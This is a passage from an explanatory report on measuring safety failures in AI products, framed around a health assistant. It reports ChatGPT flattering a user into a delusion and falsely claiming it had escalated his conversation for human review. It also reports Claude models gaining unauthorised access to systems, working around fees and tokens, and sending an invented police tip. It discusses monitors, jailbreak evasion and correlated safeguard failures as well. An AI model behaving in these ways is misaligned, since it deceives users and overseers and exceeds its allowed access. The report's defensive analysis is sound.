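*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that over about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted around three weeks, and he escaped it with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

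With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed the transcript using a set of safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and that more than 90% of the messages affirmed that he was unique. Agreement becomes worrying when it persists through weeks of increasingly strange claims, whereas a single agreeable reply is no cause for alarm, since the user may be right.

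Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The analysis supports the first part of that claim, but it can't show whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. Landymore notes that the company had not said.

The percentages also lack a comparison with harmless conversations of similar length. A rate of 85% would be a poor warning sign if the same classifiers found unwavering agreement in 80% of messages in those conversations, and a much better one if they found it in 10%. The health team could run such a classifier on a sample of long histories, with and without signs of distress, before deciding what share of flagged messages should prompt a review.

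Once Brooks realized he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and its claim hours later that the conversation was "marked for human review". Neither claim was true. ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

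A false claim like this can suppress complaints, because someone who believes a report has already been filed has little reason to file another. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support staff and described a severe psychological impact, but the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A team that classified complaints by the subject of the reply might have put his under personalisation. The health team should test whether its assistant describes its own abilities truthfully, and reviewers should classify complaints by what the user wrote.

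OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. One history can't show how often such episodes occur or whether they still do.

Testers can look for the same pattern in simulated conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each to measure how models encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It compared the models' API output with their chat interface output. By the rule of three, a product that passed all 56 conversations could still have a failure rate of about 5% under those conditions. Twenty turns is very short compared with 300 hours.

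### Distress among minors

Some safeguards for minors depend on telling an adult. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported tests with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after. Testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. Other protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual roleplay.

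Twelve accounts is a small sample, but enough to rule out a reliable alert. If alerts reached parents in more than 22% of such cases, the chance of seeing none on 12 accounts would be below 5%. This assumes the test accounts resembled those of real teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's accounts were new, and alerts might work differently on an account with a long history.

A team with a similar feature should therefore measure the share of distressed minors for whom an alert arrives and the quality of the assistant's reply. It also needs to count unnecessary alerts, because a teenager who asks about depression for a school essay may stop asking health questions if the assistant alerts a parent.

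### A trial that measured people with access

A product's logs cover only people who use it, but the product may also affect people who never open it. A randomised trial of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland raised this possibility in October 2026 (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). Fifteen of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI study assistant to their courses, and the other 15 taught without it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

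Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version of the paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a smaller and less certain fall in grades across all courses, of 0.29 standard deviations. The estimated loss for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, was more than twice that of other students.

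The assistant's usage figures could show how many students opened it and what they asked for, but not the fall in grades. Of the requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The researchers had to collect grades to find the fall, and they needed comparable classes without the assistant to attribute the fall to it.

Usage figures, however, raise a serious question about the result. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the assistant affected only its users, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations would require a loss of about 1.9 per user (0.29 / 0.15). That would move an average student to about the bottom 3% of the class, which is hard to believe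 after one or two sessions.

The assistant might have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors offered less help because they expected students to use it. Chance is another explanation. Because the researchers randomised instructors rather than students, a few strict graders in one group could have a large influence. The usual formula for the effective size of such a sample is

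effective sample = students / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of students per instructor and *ρ* is the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors. With 79 students per instructor and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.1, the 2,379 students provide about as much information as 270 independently randomised ones. Comparing sections of the same course helps, but it leaves fewer instructors to compare.

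The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that access to the assistant did harm in these courses, but weak evidence about how it did so. It also tested a particular set-up, in which the assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model, and only two instructors ended the term with it in the mode that guides students towards an answer.

A larger set of trials had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes. Its instructors designed AI tools to suit their own students, whereas the Maryland instructors adapted a common tool. The difference in results may come from the tools, how instructors introduced them or the courses, so the health team can't assume a trial of another assistant applies to its own.

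### What each kind of evidence can establish about cause

Most analyses of product data compare people who chose to use something with people who didn't. This comparison is subject to *confounding* when another factor affects both the choice and the outcome. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a later test than similar pupils who used it less. But keen pupils may practise more and also do better in tests, so the study can't establish that Goblins helped.

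Confounding can also make a product look harmful. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports on a comparison of AI users and non-users among 26,000 Chinese students. If struggling students are more likely to turn to AI, a simple comparison will count some of their earlier difficulties as an effect of AI. Similarly, two studies from OpenAI and MIT linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, but lonely people may seek out chatbots more often.

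Surveys can reach people whose harm doesn't show up in the logs, but many people don't reply, and those who came to serious harm may be the least able to. In the invented survey of reliance on wrong advice, the team contacted 200 users, and 24 of the 80 who replied had acted on the advice. The share of all 200 who acted on it could be from 12% to 72%, depending on what the other 120 did.

Complaints and published cases leave out even more harm. A user with a delusion may be delighted with the chatbot that encourages it, and someone who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and recovers may never connect the illness with the advice. Nolan mentions at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations, while OpenAI's estimate implies that over half a million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure leaves out unreported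 cases and the second includes signs with any cause, so neither estimates how many people became ill because of a chatbot.

Individual cases can still provide evidence about cause when a clinician knows the patient's history. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who are psychiatrists, describe a patient whose psychosis first appeared in connection with chatbot use. They note that it remains unclear how far such reports reflect new illness rather than existing illness that got worse. A careful case report can make a causal link plausible and suggest what to measure, but it can't rule out that the patient would have become ill anyway.

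Log analysis covers every user and shows the order in which things were said. If a user's false belief appears in the logs only after the assistant suggested it, that supports a causal link, although the user may have held the belief before mentioning it. Logs rarely contain the outcome itself, such as a hospital visit.

Randomisation deals with confounding because chance decides who gets the product. But a trial of a rare harm needs a very large number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 40 affected users per million, at the usual 5% significance level, the health team would need about 590,000 people in each group. The two groups together would be more than twice its weekly users. Trials are better suited to common outcomes, such as whether people choose a suitable next step. The team also can't give patients wrong advice on purpose, but it can test reliance on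 wrong answers with volunteers and fictional cases.

| Metric | What it can establish alone | What could provide evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | How many people received a harmful answer | Volunteers randomly given correct or wrong answers to fictional cases |
| Repeat exposure | Whether the same people keep receiving harmful answers | A fix introduced for a random half of users |
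| Reliance on wrong advice | Whether people did what the assistant advised | A randomised group that decides without the assistant |
| Complaints | What users believe went wrong | Clinical investigation of individual cases |
| Distress recognised | Whether the assistant notices distress, whatever its origin | Random access to the assistant, with distress measured in both groups |
| Distress answered properly | Whether responses meet the clinicians' standard | Two approved responses assigned at random, with follow-up |
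| Difference between groups | Whether one group fares worse | The effect of the same randomised change in each group |

### The privacy cost of a whole history

A person's conversation history reveals much more than a single conversation. A question about nausea reveals little on its own, but alongside questions about a missed period a month earlier and clinics a month later, it can reveal a pregnancy and perhaps a decision to end it. A team that links conversations to protect users creates a record that could hurt them if it leaked.

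Software can calculate many of these metrics without anyone reading the history. For example, it can keep a weekly count of each user's flagged conversations under a random identifier, and delete the identifier after three months. These counts are enough to measure repeat exposure. To find out why the ten users in the example kept receiving harmful answers, reviewers would need to read some of their conversations, under the same restrictions as for other samples.

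If the assistant requires no login, the team may have to count devices instead of people. Someone who uses a phone and a laptop then looks like two users, and repeat exposure seems rarer than it is. A family that shares a tablet looks like one user, so a child's fever, a grandparent's heart condition and a teenager's depression seem to belong to the same person. Requiring a login would improve the count but might drive away people with the most sensitive questions.

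Follow-up surveys can put users at risk. A message that asks "Did you get help after our conversation about self-harm?" could appear on a phone that a parent or a violent partner can see. The team should ask for permission during the conversation, let the user choose how to be contacted, and leave the subject out of the message. With these precautions, fewer people will reply, so the estimates will be less certain.

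## Operations: detecting, reviewing and stopping failures

When an update makes the assistant give wrong doses, the number of people at risk depends mostly on how long the fault lasts. Operations metrics track how quickly staff notice and stop a failure, how well they review the cases that reach them, and whether the safeguards are switched on.

### The timeline of an incident

Suppose an update makes the assistant misread one table in the medicines database, so it gives about 20 wrong doses an hour. All times and figures in this example are invented.

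| Time | Event | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | The fault begins | – |
| Monday 15:00 | A user reports a wrong dose | – |
| Tuesday 10:00 | A reviewer recognises an incident | Time to detect: 25 hours |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The head of clinical safety decides to switch off dosage answers | Time to decide: 4 hours |
| Tuesday 15:00 | The assistant stops giving doses | Time to contain: 1 hour |
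| Thursday 15:00 | A corrected version goes live | Time to repair: 48 hours |

The fault was live for 30 hours and produced about 600 wrong doses, 500 of them before anyone recognised the incident. Halving the repair time would have restored a useful service a day earlier but prevented none of the wrong doses.

The team's draft metric, the time from first report to correction, is 72 hours. It leaves out the six hours between the start of the fault and the first report, and includes two days after the danger has passed. The team should record all six times instead. Staff usually find out when the fault began only after they know the other times, by searching old logs for the earliest wrong dose, so every log entry needs to include the version of the model, prompt, filter and database that produced the answer.

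### Why the median hides the slowest cases

A low median duration can hide very long incidents. If ten incidents in a year lasted 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8, 90 and 700 hours from start to containment, the median would be 4 hours, but the two slowest would account for 96% of the 819-hour total. Halving the duration of the other eight would reduce the median to 2 hours but cut the total by less than 2%.

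With so few incidents, the team can list them all. For a longer list, it can report the median, the slowest case, the total hours and the share of incidents that exceeded an agreed limit. The figures should include open incidents at their current age. Otherwise, a fault that has been live for three months is not counted until someone fixes it, which makes the month of the repair look like the worst of the year.

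None of these figures include incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. This incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, so an average time to detect calculated in July would have left it out.

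### More incidents or better detection

Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four because the company searched more transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which the model also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident there, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

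That makes a total of four more credible than the earlier total of three, but finding four out of four known cases is a weak test of a scan. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* concludes more harshly that Anthropic did not notice the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts.

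Enforcement counts are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times as many. The increase may reflect more misuse, more accounts or better detection of violations. The total also includes bans for breaking rules unrelated to harmful content, such as the policy on supported regions.

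The same page gives the detection methods behind the company's reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Without the classifier, the total would have been about 13% lower for the same uploads.

The health team can check whether incidents rose or detection improved by running the new detector on old logs. Suppose the old detector found 12 incidents last quarter and the new one finds 30 this quarter. If the new detector finds 28 in last quarter's logs, almost all of the increase comes from better detection. This is one reason to keep logs for longer than would be best for privacy alone.

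### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models exploiting a software flaw on a server, working around a fee or an access token, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The form belonged to a police department, and Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that Claude used it to send an invented tip. Anthropic's report does not name most of the affected organisations, but it notes that the Philadelphia Police Department had identified itself in a press release.

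If the police learn of such a tip eight weeks after it arrives, that figure combines the time to detect the tip with the time to tell the police. A company that took seven weeks to find the tip would need better monitoring, while one that found it in a week and then waited would need to decide faster. The team should therefore separately record the time taken to notify whoever the incident affected.

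The order in which a company searches also affects how soon it finds each case. According to Rijo, Anthropic's review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations and later widened to other runs with internet access. Anthropic looked for the most severe incidents first, then milder ones. That order is sensible, but it delays the detection of minor cases, so time to detect needs a separate figure for each severity level. A simpler monitor could have helped. If the health assistant could submit forms on outside websites, for example, the team could log each submission and check the log daily without searching transcripts.

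Anthropic contained the problem by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. It says the tools blocked every case in the report, but those cases were already known, so the result probably overstates how well the tools would handle new ones. Recall on known attacks overstates an input filter's performance in the same way. Rijo also notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate how often Claude did these things, even though Anthropic judged their impact to be minimal.

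### Self-assessment

Anthropic has also started using the model that held a conversation to check that conversation for misuse. In self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then generates a short assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. The method takes little extra compute because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few words.

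On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them with no false alarms, self-assessment would flag 78% of those, or 624. It might flag none or all of the other 200, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The lower end is more likely if both tend to miss the same conversations. False alarms by the stronger classifier would widen the range.

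The false-positive rate has the same weakness. If self-assessment finds real misuse that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false positive. To learn the true rates, people have to label samples of conversations flagged by both methods, by only one and by neither.

O'Shei (2026) raises another objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. Self-assessment assumes that a model that has just been jailbroken will recognise the jailbreak when asked to review the conversation. A separate filter may be worse at interpreting the context, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

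An average could easily hide this failure, because models refuse most harmful requests, and a refused request should be easier to recognise. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 930 and answers 70. If self-assessment flags 80% of the refused requests and half of the answered ones, it flags 779 requests, or 78%, but misses 35 of the 70 harmful answers. The health team should therefore measure recall separately for requests that the model answered.

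Anthropic uses a model to summarise conversations and reveal misuse that is visible only in aggregate. The model works from a list of harms, but it is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that the list does not describe. A team that counts only the harms it listed in advance will not discover new ones through that count.

### Backlogs, appeals and repeat incidents

Flags are useful only if someone acts on them. A detector with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 11,500 of the health assistant's conversations a week. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take nearly 580 hours, the work of about 15 full-time reviewers. The team would have to send only the most urgent cases to human reviewers.

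Suppose 1,200 cases a week go to reviewers, who can handle 1,000. After ten weeks, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new one waits two weeks if reviewers take the oldest first. If they take the newest first, the median wait for finished cases is short, but the other 2,000 go unread. The backlog total also counts a confusing sentence and a possible suicide method as one case each. The team should therefore report the age of the oldest unreviewed case at each severity level.

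Reviewers can clear a backlog by deciding carelessly, which is why the team also needs a measure of how often they are wrong. One candidate is the share of decisions that staff reverse on appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000. That is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans in the same period. (Some of the appeals may concern earlier bans.)

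Neither percentage measures the share of all bans that were wrong. The number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million if the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, and around 42,000 if they were all right. People with a good case have more reason to appeal, but many who lose an account unfairly will open another or give up. Nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning. The health team should have a second reviewer check a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to do nothing, without seeing the first verdict.

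The *repeat incident rate* is the share of incidents whose cause the team had already marked as repaired. If 3 of 12 incidents this year are repeats, the rate is 25%. The result depends on how broadly the team defines a cause. Almost every incident is a repeat if the cause is "the model made a mistake", and almost none are if it is "the assistant misread row 14". A workable rule is to define the cause by the safeguard that should have stopped the failure, such as the check of dosage statements against the database. With each repair, the team should also add the failed conversation to the tests for future versions.

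### Police referrals without a baseline

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the announcement left out: which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, and how the total compares with earlier quarters. The announcement also left out the number of users and conversations.

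Santa Clara University's article gave a figure of 800 million weekly users for 2025, so 200 referrals would be one for every four million users. That rate could mean credible threats are very rare, OpenAI misses most of them, or it refers only the clearest cases. If the next total were 400, the increase could come from more violence, more users, a lower referral threshold or a better detector.

OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals help to disrupt violent plots. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt. The man spent 54 days in custody, so an unjustified referral could do serious harm to a user. A useful report would give the number of cases staff reviewed, the share they referred, the time from the first worrying message to the referral,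 and the share of referrals that police considered credible.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not said which metrics the report will contain.

### Coverage

A safeguard's recall and false-positive rate describe only the traffic it checks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, often weakly.

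The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. If Anthropic had calculated coverage from the filter's own logs, the unlogged exchanges would have been missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage would have looked like 100%. The health team should instead divide the number of filter verdicts by the number of requests the model's servers handled, taking the two numbers from separate systems.

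The team should also measure the filter's coverage, meaning the share of conversations it checks, separately for each route into the product. Suppose that a tool for hospital staff carries 1,000 of the assistant's million weekly conversations and bypasses the filter. Overall coverage is still 99.9%, even though the filter checks none of the staff tool's conversations. A daily test can reveal such a gap much sooner. The team sets the filter to block a particular harmless message, sends that message through every route, and raises an alarm if it gets through on any of them.

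Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every human message from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This gives some reassurance about what contractors did with the access, but it depends on Sonnet 5's recall. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is what the mistake implies about others like it, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

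Coverage can also differ between safeguards on the same traffic. Some business customers do not let Anthropic retain their conversations, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that flags such misuse while these customers' conversations stay in their own cloud. It entered public beta in November. A product with a similar arrangement should report one coverage figure for its filters and another for monitoring across conversations.

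### After a change of model, prompt or filter

Even an update that seems minor can cause large shifts in any of the metrics in the earlier layers. The team should keep a dated record of every change to the model, system prompt, filters, database and judge, and avoid changing two at once. If a new prompt and a new filter go live on the same day and refusals double, the team won't know which to undo.

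Suppliers also make changes that their customers don't control. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. A health product built on Fable 5 would have changed too, even if its own team had done nothing. Running a fixed set of allowed and forbidden questions every day would catch many such changes. The set needs both kinds of question, as did Anthropic's check of its retrained biology filter.

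In a *staged release*, a new version goes to a small share of users before everyone gets it. If the faulty update had gone to 5% of users, it would have given one wrong dose an hour instead of 20. But the first report came after about 120 wrong doses, which would have taken five days at that rate. The response took another 24 hours, which would have added 24 wrong doses instead of 480, for a total of 144 instead of 600. A staged release limits the harm while staff respond, but if the team relies on complaints, about as many people may be harmed before the first complaint as in a full release.

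The team can do better by comparing the new version's users with a randomly chosen group of the same size who use the old version during the same week. Comparing with last week instead could lead the team to mistake the start of the flu season for an effect of the update. If each group has 50,000 conversations, and the old version refuses 500 requests and the new one 620, the team should investigate, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Harmful answers are too rare for this method, as they are for replayed conversations. The team would expect only three or four in the old version's group.

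Checking many metrics creates false alarms. If the team compares 40 metrics and treats each difference at the usual 5% significance level as a warning, it should expect about two warnings from an update that changed nothing. The team can choose a few metrics in advance as grounds for stopping a release, and use the others to decide what to review.

A *rollback drill* tests whether staff can return to the old version quickly. The team plants a fault in a test copy of the assistant without telling anyone on duty and times each stage from detection to containment. A drill might reveal that the old model cannot read the new database format, or that the only person with permission to switch versions is on holiday. Some drills should take place at night or at weekends, because a drill on a Tuesday morning shows only how the team performs at its best. Rolling back does not help the 600 parents who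 already have a wrong dose. If the assistant requires no login, the team may have no way to reach them except a public notice, so the drill should include writing that notice.

Safeguards can also become less effective even if the product doesn't change, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on deployment safeguards. The daily questions and the comparison of versions cannot detect this, so the team still needs its monthly red-team attacks.

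### Legal reporting deadlines

Some incidents also trigger legal reporting deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for high-risk systems. A health product may also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and its data protection law, the GDPR.

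| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model providers | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
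| AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |

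The two state laws would probably not bind the health team, which uses a model but did not train one. SB 53 also covers only a narrow set of incidents, such as deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model, so a wrong dose of paracetamol would not normally qualify. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A provider therefore has to check which date applies to its system. For medical devices, the Act leaves most injury reporting to the Medical Device Regulation. That regulation applies only if the assistant counts as a device, which depends largely on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

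Deadlines under these laws run from different moments, so the team needs a record of who knew what and when. Suppose Monday's fault had exposed patients' records in the EU instead of giving wrong doses. If the service became aware of the breach when the reviewer recognised it, at 10:00 on Tuesday, the GDPR deadline would be 10:00 on Friday. If a regulator decided that the user's report on Monday was clear enough to make the service aware of the breach, the deadline would be 15:00 on Thursday.

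## Calculating what gets through all the layers

In the invented week, 2,000 conversations contain a forbidden request, and in 70 of them a harmful answer reaches a user. If the health team had tested each safeguard alone and multiplied the results, it would have expected 16.

### From miss rates to the leak rate

A harmful answer reaches a user only if the input filter passes the request, the model answers it, and the output filter passes the answer. The probability of all three failures is

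P(input filter misses) × P(model answers, given that the input filter missed) × P(output filter misses, given that both earlier layers failed).

The second and third terms are *conditional miss rates*, because each is measured only on the cases that earlier layers let through. The leak rate is the product multiplied by the number of forbidden requests per million conversations.

| Layer | Miss rate when tested alone | Cases left, predicted | Miss rate on the cases it receives | Cases left, actual |
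|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | – | 2,000 | – | 2,000 |
| Input filter | 10% | 200 | 10% | 200 |
| Model | 20% | 40 | 50% | 100 |
| Output filter | 40% | 16 | 70% | 70 |

The separate tests here use the same mix of requests as live traffic. The earlier set of 500 forbidden prompts was easier. The model answered only 8% of those, and the output filter missed 25% of the harmful answers. Those rates would predict only 4 leaks.

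Multiplying the separate rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition and also says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Assuming independence can make the risk look very small. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the chance that every protection fails at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent.

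Without that assumption, testing each layer separately puts only loose limits on the number of leaks. Miss rates of 10%, 20% and 40% are compatible with any number from 0 to 200, because leaks can't exceed the 200 requests that the input filter misses.

A layer's conditional miss rate also changes when an earlier layer changes. Suppose a better input filter catches 100 of the 200 requests it used to miss. The number of leaks will stay at 70 if those are the 100 requests that the model refuses anyway, but will fall to zero if they include all 70 that currently reach users.

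### Why hard cases get past several layers

Layers can fail together without sharing a defect if some requests are harder than others for every layer to stop. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 forbidden requests are disguised, for example as fiction, and the other 1,600 are plain.

| | Requests | Input filter misses | Model answers | Output filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,600 | 2.5%, leaving 40 | 10%, leaving 4 | 32%, leaving 1 |
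| Disguised | 400 | 40%, leaving 160 | 60%, leaving 96 | 72%, leaving 69 |
| All, each layer tested alone | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Within each group of requests, the layers fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates gives the correct share that gets through all of them. Multiplying the miss rates for the whole week gives the wrong share, because the input filter changes the mix of requests. It removes nearly all the plain ones, which raises the disguised share from a fifth of the requests that arrive to four fifths of those that reach the model.

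For two layers, a formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, gives the size of the effect. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same cases, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For the input filter and the model, *p*₁ is 0.1, *p*₂ is 0.2 and they fail together on 5% of requests, so *ρ* is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.25. This correlation raises the number of harmful drafts from 40 to 100, although many people would call it weak.

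### Evidence that safeguards fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, or 29 actions. Combining one judge with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

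Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

ln(share missed by all) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers when Yang counted an action sent to a person for review as a miss. Using judges from different companies had no clear advantage. For the health assistant, the formula gives ln 0.035 / ln 0.2, or about 2.1, so its three layers are equivalent to about two independent ones.

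A layer's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The basic rules caught 86 missed actions in total when added to each of four such groups in turn, compared with 22 for a fourth judge.

Not every rule set is good enough. The rules missed 53% of the actions in a collection they were not written for. On another team's collection, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write something that none of them matches.

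Models probably share errors partly because they resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure can't be applied to safety filters because the questions tested knowledge, but the result is a reason to doubt that two strong language models will make different mistakes.

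Combining different kinds of detector helps in some cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe like the one in their first stage and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. The probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than either alone. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, which return a probability instead of text. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. A product team therefore has to measure how much its own detectors' errors overlap.

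It is not yet settled how much of the overlap between failures comes from the difficulty of the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and old model. Among the six weaker safeguards, request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between failures, but 34% on a second model. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty and misses are defined. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one filter with another of the same strength will achieve little, and the team would do better to work on the hard requests.

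Layers are still useful. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested attacks against models with filters on both inputs and outputs, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. Testing a model without its filters can therefore overstate the danger from a product. But the input and output checks did not always fail independently. Against one automated attack on Mistral 7B, Llama Guard caught 87% of the inputs and 76% of the outputs. If the two checks had been independent, 3% of attacks would have passed both, but 9% did. Some other combinations of attack and model showed no such gap.

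### Allowed requests that any layer can stop

A harmful answer has to get past every layer, but one layer is enough to stop a harmless request. If layer *i* wrongly stops a share *fᵢ* of the allowed requests it receives, then

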